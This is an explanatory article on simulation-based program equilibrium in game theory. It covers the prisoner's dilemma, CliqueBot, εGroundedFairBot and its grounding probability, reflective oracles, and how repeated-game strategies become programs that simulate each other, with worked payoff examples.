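# Simulation-based program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that run each other

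## Games played by programs that can run each other

In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's move. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs, one per player, such that no player would do better by submitting a different one. Simulation-based program equilibrium concerns programs that simulate their opponents by running their code, then choose a move based on the result. Such programs can cooperate in games where players who choose their moves directly have no reason to. Most of the theory starts from one such game, the prisoner's dilemma.

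### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two strangers each choose between taking 1 for themselves and giving 3 to the other, and each cares only about their own total. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who developed much of the theory of simulation-based programs, explains the game this way to the podcast host Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting. With player 1's payoff first in each cell, the outcomes are:

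| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, and the same holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

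According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess.

### Program games

An old argument for cooperating anyway is that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds this argument "unusual" and declines to settle it, because that would require settling questions about free will and backwards causation. He replaces the players with computer programs that can read each other, an idea he takes from the economist Ken Binmore,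 so that whether two players are alike becomes a matter of fact.

The construction works for any ordinary game, which becomes the *base game*. In the two-player case, player 1 submits a program $p_1$ and player 2 a program $p_2$. A computer runs $p_1$ with the text of $p_2$ as input, which yields an action $p_1(p_2)$ in the base game, and runs $p_2$ on the text of $p_1$ in the same way. Player $i$ then receives

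$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_i$ is that player's payoff function in the base game. Programs may randomise, in which case the payoffs are averages. With more players, each program receives the texts of all the others. The result is a game in its own right whose "moves" are programs, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of that larger game.

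A program that never halts never picks an action, and this problem becomes important once programs can run each other. Tennenholtz avoids it by using a small programming language without loops. Programs in this language can compare texts and branch on the result but cannot run other programs, so they always halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions another option, which is to count a program that does not halt as defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined in that case and considers only programs that halt against each other with probability 1.

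Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games might model AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts, and institutions that operate under public rules. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. The model fits badly where players benefit from keeping their code secret. Trading algorithms, for example, already play against one another, but one's gain is mostly another's loss, and their owners have good reason not to reveal the code.

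### CliqueBot

Two very simple programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. If players could submit only these, the program game would just be the prisoner's dilemma again. CliqueBot uses its access to the opponent's code:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

With these three programs available, the payoffs are:

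| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

DefectBot is no longer the best choice against every opponent, because it earns 1 against CliqueBot, while a second CliqueBot earns 3. CliqueBot defects against every other program, and a player can earn at most 1 against a defector. So if both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and neither can gain by switching. Access to source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium, but two DefectBots are still an equilibrium too, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot.

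CliqueBot has to recognise its own text, and it is not obvious how a program can do this without being given a copy of itself. It cannot store its whole text inside itself, because the whole is longer than any proper part. Howard solves this by writing the program in two halves. The first half is a set of instructions, and the second is a quotation of the first. The instructions check that the opponent's first half matches the quotation and that its second half is the same text in quotation marks. Only a copy of the program passes both checks. Howard published a working 37-line version in BASIC. Much of the later literature instead assumes that every program can read its own code.

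Howard also imagines a tournament of five CliqueBots (he calls the program MIRROR) and five DefectBots, in which each entrant plays every other once. With the payoffs above, a DefectBot scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 3 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 17. Howard's own payoffs reward mutual cooperation slightly less, so his totals are 13 for a CliqueBot and 9 for a DefectBot.

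Several people came up with this program. Oesterheld lists R. Preston McAfee in an unpublished 1984 paper, Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz in 2004, who coined the term "program equilibrium". Howard learned of McAfee's result only as his own paper was going to press.

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code matches its own character for character. If two players both intend to cooperate but one program contains an extra space that has no effect on what it does, the comparison fails and they get 1 each. The comparison also fails if one program swaps the branches, because "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" is the same rule written as different text. Howard saw this problem at once, and pictured a population divided into types that cooperate within a type and defect across types, "although the differences between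 types are minute".

Howard partly fixes this by comparing only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs can then differ everywhere else, but their subroutines must still match character for character. He also points out that one can write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves. This answers the complaint that CliqueBot cooperates only because it is really playing against itself, but it makes coordination harder, since the players must now agree on two texts and on who submits which. Agreeing on a text may be easy if the players can talk beforehand, but it is almost impossible if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for many purposes at once.

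The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't account for any of this. Two CliqueBots qualify because neither player can gain by changing programs, however much both would lose if one player made a typing error. Researchers say that CliqueBot is not "robust", though Oesterheld concedes to Filan that robustness is still an intuitive notion with no agreed formal definition. The shared intuition is that a program should respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Researchers have pursued this in two ways, by having programs search for formal proofs about the opponent's behaviour and by having them run the opponent.

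### Which payoffs an equilibrium can give

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that text comparison can support. Stating the full range takes two definitions.

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can obtain it on average by some choice of strategies. A strategy may be random, such as "cooperate with probability 0.6", but the players must randomise independently. Payoffs are *feasible with correlation* if the players can obtain them on average when allowed to share a coin toss. For example, suppose two players each pick A or B, and get 2 and 1 if both pick A, 1 and 2 if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. They can average 1.5 each by both picking A when a shared coin lands heads and B when it lands tails, but not by randomising independently, because they would then sometimes differ.

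A player's *minimax payoff* is the least that the other players can hold that player to, when that player answers as well as possible:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i}).$$

Here $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player $i$, again with independent randomisation, and $a_i$ for player $i$'s action. If the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability $q$, defecting earns $4q + (1-q) = 1 + 3q$ and cooperating earns $3q$, so defecting is the best response. The opponent minimises the payoff from defecting by setting $q = 0$, so the minimax payoff is 1. Payoffs are *individually rational* if every player gets at least their minimax payoff, and *strictly* so if every player gets more.

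Tennenholtz proved that a list of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible (without correlation) and individually rational. Results of this kind are called *folk theorems* because game theorists knew the first one, about repeated games, long before anyone published it.

The theorem allows some unequal outcomes. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of one player who cooperates 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. The first player averages $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4$ and the second $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects against any program whose text differs from the agreed one, so deviating would earn the second player at most 1. The first player could cooperate as little as one third of the time, which would give the second player an average of 1. Below that rate, the second player would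 do better by defecting.

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof are more elaborate versions of CliqueBot. They compare texts, play the agreed strategies if all the texts match, and hold a player who submitted something else to the minimax payoff. The theorem therefore covers a great many outcomes, but in every case a stray space in one program's text is enough to trigger the punishment. Much of the later work examines how many of these outcomes can still be equilibria when programs can only simulate one another.

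### Repeated games and tit for tat

The older folk theorems are about repeated games, and the simulation-based programs use strategies adapted from those games. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round the game ends with a fixed probability ε. Otherwise, they play another round, remembering what happened before.

The best-known strategy for this game is *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to Howard, it had the highest total score in almost every tournament. It did so even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

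Against tit for tat, a defection brings in 1 extra now. In the next round, if there is one, the opponent defects in return, and that costs 3. The expected cost is 3(1 − ε), so defecting does not pay as long as

$$3(1-ε) \ge 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad ε \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player who defects gains 1 but loses 2.7 on average. Two players who use tit for tat are then in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

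The uncertain ending matters because if both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. Round 99 then has no influence on round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A program game has only one round, so a player can't be punished in a later round for defecting. But the opponent can examine the player's program before moving, which serves the same purpose. CliqueBot examines the program by reading its source code, while an approach modeled on tit for tat would observe what the program does.

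### Two programs that copy each other

The obvious improvement on CliqueBot is therefore the copying program, which runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and does whatever the opponent's program does. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, even if either contains extra spaces. It would work well if player 1 had to submit first and player 2 could see the program before replying. Player 2 would know that the copying program would match the action of any program that halts, so cooperating would be worth 3 and defecting 1.

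The trouble comes when both players have the same good idea. Let A and B be two copying programs, and follow the computation:

1. To find player 1's action, the computer runs A with B as input.
2. A's one instruction is to run the opponent, so this starts B with A as input.
3. B's one instruction is also to run the opponent, so this starts A with B as input.
4. That is the same call as in step 1, and it leads to the same next call.

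After a thousand calls, a thousand programs are each waiting for the result of the one they started, and none has chosen an action. Counting the calls also shows that the programs never finish. Suppose A needed a finite number of calls $T$ to reach a decision about B. By symmetry, B would need $T$ calls to reach a decision about A. But A's computation consists of its own call plus all of B's, so $T = 1 + T$, which no finite number satisfies.

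The rule "do what the other does" is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in the rule determines which one the programs reach. Running the code doesn't determine it either, because each call starts another. Howard ran into the same regress in his imaginary tournament and concluded that the tournament's rules would need a time limit. Without a limit, the chain ends only if some call returns an action without starting another. A program can allow for this by cooperating with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent.

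## The grounded program for the prisoner's dilemma

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed this change to the copying program. The result goes by the name εGroundedFairBot:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent with my code as input
               and do whatever it does
```

The line that cooperates with probability ε is the grounding, where a chain of simulations can end. Useful values of ε lie strictly between 0 and 1. With ε = 0 the program is the copying program, which never finishes against itself, and with ε = 1 it is CooperateBot.

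### A run against a copy

Suppose both players submit the program with ε = 0.1. A program can act with probability 0.1 by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is below 0.1. To find player 1's action, the computer runs player 1's program, and the run might go like this:

| Call | Program | Number drawn | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1's | 0.62 | Runs player 2's program |
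| 2 | Player 2's, simulated | 0.35 | Runs player 1's program |
| 3 | Player 1's, simulated | 0.04 | Cooperates |

Call 3 returns "cooperate" to call 2, which returns the same action to call 1, so player 1 cooperates. The computer then finds player 2's action in a separate run with new random numbers, so that run may have a different length. If its first number is 0.07, for example, player 2's program cooperates at once.

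Two copies of the program always cooperate, although each call has only a 10% chance of cooperating without running the other program. A chain of calls can end only at a call that draws a low number, and that call cooperates. Every other call copies the result it receives, so every call in the chain cooperates, however long the chain is.

The program does not contain the word "defect" and defects only when a simulated opponent has defected. If the grounding line were "defect" instead, two copies would always defect, by the same reasoning. The blind action therefore determines whether the two copies cooperate or defect.

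Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The deepest call corresponds to the first round, and each call further out corresponds to a later round. The same translation works for other strategies and other two-player games.

### How long a run takes

Let $N$ be the number of simulated calls in a run between two copies. Each call starts another with probability 1 − ε and stops with probability ε, so

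$$P(N = k) = (1-ε)^k\,ε.$$

The number of simulated calls follows a geometric distribution, and the chance of at least $k$ calls is $(1-ε)^k$. With ε = 0.1, about one run in 200 makes 50 or more calls, and about one in 38,000 makes 100 or more. Because this chance shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, the program halts with probability 1, although the number of calls has no upper limit.

Adding up the chances of at least one call, at least two calls and so on gives the average:

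$$E[N] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-ε)^k = \frac{1-ε}{ε}.$$

At ε = 0.1, a run makes 9 simulated calls on average, though just over half of all runs make 6 or fewer. Each player's action needs a separate run, so a whole game takes 18 simulated calls on average.

The copying program never finishes because $T$, the total number of calls including the original one, would have to satisfy $T = 1 + T$. With grounding, each call starts another only with probability 1 − ε, so the average total satisfies $T = 1 + (1-ε)T$. This gives $T = 1/ε$, or 10 calls at ε = 0.1. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post on ways to avoid long simulations, describes the same fact in terms of single calls, each of which directly starts 1 − ε further calls on average. Because that number is below 1, the chain of calls eventually ends.

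εGroundedFairBot's running time depends on its opponent. Against DefectBot, it makes at most one simulated call, because DefectBot answers without running anything. Against a program that never halts, εGroundedFairBot never halts either, unless it randomly cooperates in its first call without simulating its opponent.

### Why cooperating is the best reply

For two copies to be in equilibrium, player 2 must have no program that earns more than 3 against player 1's εGroundedFairBot. Player 2 has infinitely many programs to choose from, but a single number captures all that matters about each of them. Let $x$ be the probability that player 2's program cooperates when it receives player 1's code. A simulation gives player 2's program exactly the input it receives in the real game, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability $x$. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability

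$$y = ε + (1-ε)x.$$

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 whenever the other cooperates, and 1 more whenever the player defects. Player 2's average payoff is therefore

$$3y + (1-x) = 1 + 3ε + (2-3ε)\,x.$$

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with $x$, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, as another εGroundedFairBot does, and earns 3. At ε = 2/3, every opponent earns 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3, defecting earns more than 3. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. CooperateBot also earns 3 against the program, so a player who switches to it neither gains nor loses.

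With ε = 0.1, player 2's payoff is $1.3 + 1.7x$:

| Player 2's program | Player 2 earns | εGroundedFairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |

DefectBot gets 4 in the 10% of games where εGroundedFairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.3. εGroundedFairBot gets 0 in those 10% and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. If DefectBot played CliqueBot instead, both programs would get 1, so the grounding lowers εGroundedFairBot's average payoff against DefectBot by 0.1 and raises DefectBot's by 0.3.

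The limit of 2/3 is the same as for tit for tat in the repeated game, because in both cases the opponent copies a defection with probability 1 − ε.

Other payoffs give other limits. A common version of the prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and pays 5 to a lone defector and 0 to the cooperator who faces one. Suppose ε = 0.4 in that game. DefectBot earns $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.6$ against εGroundedFairBot, less than the 3 from always cooperating, so it might seem that the equilibrium holds. But a program that cooperates 90% of the time does slightly better than either. εGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.94$, and the opponent earns

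$$0.9 \times 0.94 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0.94 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0.06 \times 1 \approx 3.01.$$

Defecting occasionally raises a player's payoff there because a lone defector gets 2 more than under mutual cooperation, twice the gain in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Comparing only full cooperation with full defection is therefore not enough, and repeating the calculation for every $x$ shows that ε must be at most 1/3.

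### Choosing ε

Within the permitted range, a smaller ε leaves less for a defector to take but makes the program slower against a copy. For the original payoffs:

| ε | Average simulated calls against a copy | DefectBot earns | εGroundedFairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.003 | 0.999 |

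The program loses ε on average to a defector and needs about 1/ε calls to cooperate with a copy, so cutting the loss to a tenth makes the run about ten times as long. The payoffs of the program game don't count computing time, so judged by payoffs alone, ε should be as small as possible while staying positive. In practice, the choice depends on how much computation the calls take and how many defectors a player expects to meet. Memory also limits the choice, because each call has to wait for the one it started. Python by default allows about 1,000 calls to wait on one another, and with ε = 0.001 more than a third of runs would exceed that.

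The two players can use different values of ε. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld states that a program with ε₁ and one with ε₂ cooperate and are in equilibrium if both values lie between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is above 0. The upper limit applies to both values because each player's ε affects how much the other can gain by defecting. Only one value has to be above 0 because that is enough to make both programs halt.

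Suppose player 1 uses ε = 0.1 and player 2 uses 0, so that player 2's program only copies. Every second call in a chain runs player 1's program, which has a 10% chance of ending the chain. The run that determines player 1's action makes 18 simulated calls on average, twice as many as when both use 0.1, and the run that determines player 2's action makes 19. Both players still cooperate.

A player who was sure that the other's value was positive would therefore do best to choose 0, because the player's program would then never cooperate with a defector. But if both players choose 0, their programs never halt. Choosing a small positive value ensures that they halt even if the other player chooses 0.

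### What an implementation needs

In *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, the program is a few lines of Python. It draws a random number, returns "cooperate" if the number is below ε, and otherwise returns the result of calling the opponent. Cooper and colleagues point out that the opponent's code need not be easy to interpret, since the program only has to run it. The opponent could therefore be a large neural network.

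The program needs access to its own code because it has to pass that code to the opponent it simulates. If it passed some other program instead, the simulation would show how the opponent treats that other program, which may be quite different from how the opponent treats the original. A program that can read its own source can easily pass it on, and in the Python version the program passes itself to the opponent as an object.

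Without such help, the program can be a *quine*, a program that reconstructs its own text. Howard's CliqueBot contained a quotation of its own instructions in order to recognise a copy. The same trick lets εGroundedFairBot produce the text it needs:

```
t = "t = @
me = t with its first @ replaced by t in quotation marks
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: do what opponent(me) does"
me = t with its first @ replaced by t in quotation marks
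with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: do what opponent(me) does
```

The variable `t` holds the whole program except for one gap, marked `@`, where the quotation of `t` belongs. The program fills the gap with `t` itself, in quotation marks, and stores the resulting complete program text in `me`. Oesterheld refers to an earlier write-up with a working quine version in Scheme.

Every call must also draw a new random number. Suppose ε = 0.1 and each simulation reused the number from the call that started it. If the first number were 0.62, every call in the chain would start another simulation and never reach the grounding. The same would happen with any first number above 0.1, so the programs would hang 90% of the time. An implementation that restarts its random number generator from the same seed in each simulation would make this mistake.

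The danger is easiest to see in a model where random numbers are part of a program's input. In an appendix, Oesterheld gives each program an endless string of random bits and has εGroundedFairBot cooperate if the first $n$ bits are all 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 3$, ε is 1/8 and a run makes 7 simulated calls on average. Each simulation needs its own string. The model also lets a program choose which random numbers its simulations receive, and Cooper and colleagues use this in their many-player programs.

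### Sampling the depth

Filan told Oesterheld that the long exchanges at small ε are wasteful. With ε = 0.001, two copies make about a thousand calls and always reach the same answer. A proof-based program only needs time to find its proof, and that time doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a good compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) could avoid most of the work.

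If the compiler recognises that both programs are grounded programs of this kind with the same ε, it can draw the depth of the chain directly from the geometric distribution. A single random number $r$ between 0 and 1 is enough, because

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln r}{\ln(1-ε)} \right\rfloor$$

has the same distribution as the number of simulated calls, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ε = 0.1 and $r = 0.2$, the depth is 15. The compiler then takes the blind action of whichever program the chain would have stopped at, and applies the two programs' responses in turn until it is back at the top. For εGroundedFairBot the blind action is "cooperate" and every response is to copy. The compiler can see that the answer is "cooperate" at any depth, so it need not draw one. For programs with more complicated responses the depth can matter.

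This shortcut depends on recognising the opponent's code, which is what made CliqueBot so fragile, but a failure does much less harm here. If an extra space prevents the compiler from recognising a copy, it can still run the simulation as usual, and the programs cooperate after a longer wait. Filan suggests a simpler version, which cooperates immediately if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise runs εGroundedFairBot.

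### NicerBot and reflective oracles

Copying programs with a small chance of blind cooperation are older than Oesterheld's paper. In 2013, someone in a forum discussion of a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs posted a program called MimicBot with essentially the same code. Jessica Taylor later described a version called NicerBot, which replaces the simulation with a question to a *reflective oracle*.

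A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions such as "does program A output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even if A itself consults the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes such devices as a foundation for classical game theory. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may give either answer or choose at random. This avoids contradictions when, for example, a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The only consistent solution is that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers at random.

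NicerBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, which it learns from the oracle. Against DefectBot it defects with probability 1 − ε. If two copies cooperate with probability $p$, then

$$p = ε + (1-ε)p,$$

and the only solution for a positive ε is $p = 1$. Oesterheld has since written that εGroundedFairBot is essentially this program under another name.

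NicerBot needs ε to rule out the wrong answers; it would halt without ε because the oracle answers at once. With ε = 0, the equation becomes $p = p$, which every probability satisfies, so the oracle could just as well return mutual defection. Filan mentions in the interview that the plain copying program could work with reflective oracles, but that this would depend on the oracle.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post about programs that receive predictions of each other, objects that NicerBot "is not a best response to itself". That conflicts with the calculation for εGroundedFairBot, but the post also describes a slightly different program, which cooperates with probability $x + ε$, capped at 1, when its opponent cooperates with probability $x$. An opponent can then cooperate with probability $1 - ε$ and earn $3 + ε$, because this program still cooperates with certainty.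 Taylor's version instead adds $ε(1-x)$ to the opponent's probability, which shrinks to 0 as $x$ approaches 1. An opponent that defects with any positive probability therefore faces less than full cooperation, and for ε up to 2/3 it gains nothing by defecting.

The post's alternative, ProbabilisticFairBot, gives defectors no bonus. It copies a prediction of the opponent's action, or cooperates if the prediction is empty. Empty predictions have probability zero in the actual game and serve only to start the process that generates the predictions. Two copies still cooperate, because that process starts with "cooperate" and each program copies it. A commenter on the post doubts that real agents would have such predictions and expects that they would have to compute them themselves. εGroundedFairBot does this by running the opponent, but as a result it has a small chance of cooperating with a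 defector.

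## Turning a repeated-game strategy into a program for any two-player game

εGroundedFairBot has two features that suit the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates when it acts without simulating, and it copies its opponent when it does simulate. In the same paper, which appeared in print in 2019, Oesterheld leaves both choices to the designer. The resulting program, εGroundedπBot, can play any two-player game:

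```
εGroundedπBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: play the opening move
    otherwise: run opponent with my code as input
               and play π(the action it returns)
```

Here π stands for a *policy* (not the number), which is a rule that gives a reply to each action the opponent might take. Both the opening move and the replies may be random. If the opening move is "cooperate" and the policy is to copy, the program is εGroundedFairBot. But copying makes no sense when the players choose from different sets of actions, as a buyer and a seller do, so the designer needs another policy for those games.

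Filan suggests choosing a good outcome of the game and writing a program that opens with its own part in that outcome, then keeps to it if the simulated opponent plays the other part. If the opponent doesn't, the program either punishes it or falls back on an action that leaves the program's player reasonably well off whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld adds the option of being slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope that both players move gradually towards a better outcome. Oesterheld guesses that punishment is enough to get all the equilibria, and that the more generous policies matter mainly for coping with unexpected opponents.

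### From simulated calls to rounds

All of these policies are also strategies for a repeated game like the one described earlier, in which another round follows with probability 1 − ε. *Repeated Games*, an introductory text, gives the example of firms that bid for a city's building contracts without knowing whether there will be another contract. If each player has a fixed opening move and afterwards replies only to the opponent's last action, player 1's move in the final round comes about as follows:

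1. With probability ε, the final round is also the first, and player 1 plays the opening move.
2. Otherwise, player 1 replies to player 2's move in the previous round.
3. With probability ε, that previous round was the first, and player 2's move there was an opening move. Otherwise, it was a reply to player 1's move one round earlier.
4. The same reasoning continues back to the first round.

A run of player 1's program goes through the same steps, with a simulated call in place of each earlier round. A run with $N$ simulated calls corresponds to a repeated game of $N + 1$ rounds, and both have probability $(1-ε)^N ε$. The program's action therefore has the same distribution as player 1's move in the final round. At ε = 0.1, the repeated game averages 10 rounds and a run averages 10 calls, including the original one.

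This sequence contains only half the moves in the repeated game. If the game ends in round 5, player 1's final move depends on player 2's move in round 4, which depends on player 1's move in round 3, and so on. The remaining moves lead up to player 2's final move, which the computer finds in a separate run. One simulation per call is enough because each player replies only to the other's last action.

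A program can't gain by behaving well in simulations and badly in the real game, because it can't tell whether it is being simulated, just as players in the repeated game don't know which round is the last.

A player in a repeated game usually cares about the total over all rounds, while the program game pays only once. Fortunately, the two are proportional. Round $t$ takes place with probability $(1-ε)^{t-1}$ and is the final round with probability $ε(1-ε)^{t-1}$. If $u_t$ is a player's average payoff in round $t$, then

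$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} ε(1-ε)^{t-1} u_t}_{\text{average payoff in the final round}} = ε \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-ε)^{t-1} u_t}_{\text{average total}}.$$

A strategy that earns more in total therefore also earns more in the final round.

### What carries over

Oesterheld proves that the programs "inherit properties of the underlying strategy" for the repeated game. One such property is exploitability, meaning how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Oesterheld tells Filan that the program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy. For example, tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round and nothing afterwards, and εGroundedFairBot loses the corresponding amount when it cooperates blindly.

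Payoffs carry over most simply from the repeated game when they are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. For a later version of the program, Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff in such games is ε times their average total in the repeated game.

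Separability matters because the computer finds the two players' actions in separate runs, which may have different lengths. In the repeated game, both final moves always come from the same round. In the earlier example, two players each pick A or B. Both get nothing if they differ. If both pick A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and if both pick B, these payoffs are swapped. Suppose each player starts with A and then always picks the option the other did not pick in the previous round. In the repeated game, they always match, alternating between both picking A and both picking B. The programs built from these strategies match only when the numbers of simulated calls in the two runs are both even or both odd. At ε = 0.1 that happens about half the time, and player 1 earns 0.78 on average, compared with 1.53 in the repeated game.

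With additively separable payoffs, it is also easy to check whether two of these programs are in equilibrium. Write player 2's payoff as $f(a) + h(b)$, where $a$ is player 1's action and $b$ is player 2's. Suppose player 1 submits an εGroundedπBot with opening move $a_0$. If player 2's program always plays $b$, player 2 earns

$$ε f(a_0) + (1-ε) f(π(b)) + h(b),$$

with an average in place of $f(π(b))$ if the reply is random. A program that randomises over several actions earns an average of these values, so it can't beat the best single action. Player 2 therefore needs to compare only as many numbers as there are actions.

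The repeated game leads to the same comparison. Playing $b$ in some round brings $h(b)$ in that round and, if the game continues, which happens with probability 1 − ε, $f(π(b))$ in the next. So two strategies of this kind are in equilibrium in the repeated game exactly when the programs built from them are in equilibrium in the program game.

### An illustration with gifts

For example, suppose each player can give the other 0, 1 or 2 units of some good. Each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. If both give 2, each gets 6 − 2 = 4. Without programs, each player always does better by giving nothing, so both get 0. Let ε = 0.1 throughout.

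Policy A opens with 2 and then copies. Against a partner who gives $g$ units on average, it gives $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9g$ units on average, so the partner earns

$$3(0.2 + 0.9g) - g = 0.6 + 1.7g.$$

For each unit it gives, the partner loses 1 and gets back 0.9 units worth 3 each, for a net gain of 1.7. The partner therefore does best by giving 2, which is what another copy of the program gives. So two copies are in equilibrium and earn 4 each.

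Policy B starts more cautiously, giving 0, but is more generous later, giving one unit more than its partner gave, up to 2. When two copies meet, each gives 0 if its run involves no simulated calls, 1 if it involves one, and 2 if it involves more. These cases have probabilities of 10%, 9% and 81%, so the average gift is 1.71 units and each player earns an average of $2 \times 1.71 = 3.42$.

The table compares partners who always give the same amount:

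| Partner always gives | Partner earns against A | A earns | Partner earns against B | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

A partner who always gives 1 earns 4.4 against B, while a copy of B earns only 3.42, so two copies of B are not in equilibrium. B replies to a gift of 1 with 2 units, the most it can give, so a partner gets nothing more in return for giving a second unit. A different opening move would not solve this. If B opened with 2, two copies would always give 2 and earn 4 each, but a partner who always gave 1 would earn 5.

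B is also more exploitable than A. In the program game, a partner who gives nothing finishes 0.8 ahead of A and 3.6 ahead of B. In the repeated game, A gives such a partner 2 units in the first round and nothing after that. The partner gains 6 and A loses 2, so the partner leads by 8, which becomes 8ε = 0.8 in the program game. B gives nothing in the first round but one unit in every later round. Each unit puts the partner 4 further ahead, and there are 9 later rounds on average, so the lead is 36 in the repeated game and 3.6 in the program game.

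A smaller ε therefore protects A but not B. At ε = 0.01, a partner can finish only 0.08 ahead of A, because A is generous to such a partner only in its opening move. The lead over B rises to 3.96, because B's flaw is in its policy, which B uses more often when ε is smaller. Exploitability measures the gap between the players' earnings, but an equilibrium depends only on what each player earns. Giving nothing is not the most profitable way to play against B, even though it puts the partner ahead, since it earns the partner only 2.7 at ε = 0.1.

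Filan's recipe with punishment can also support unequal outcomes. Suppose the players agree that player 1 gives 1 unit and player 2 gives 2, so that player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 1. Each program opens with its agreed gift, repeats it if the simulated partner gave at least the agreed amount, and otherwise gives nothing. If player 2 gives nothing, player 1's program still gives 1 unit in the 10% of games where it acts without simulating its partner, so player 2 earns 0.3 on average. Player 2 would earn even less by giving 1 unit. Player 1 would earn 0.6 by giving nothing and 4 by giving 2 units, so neither player gains by deviating.

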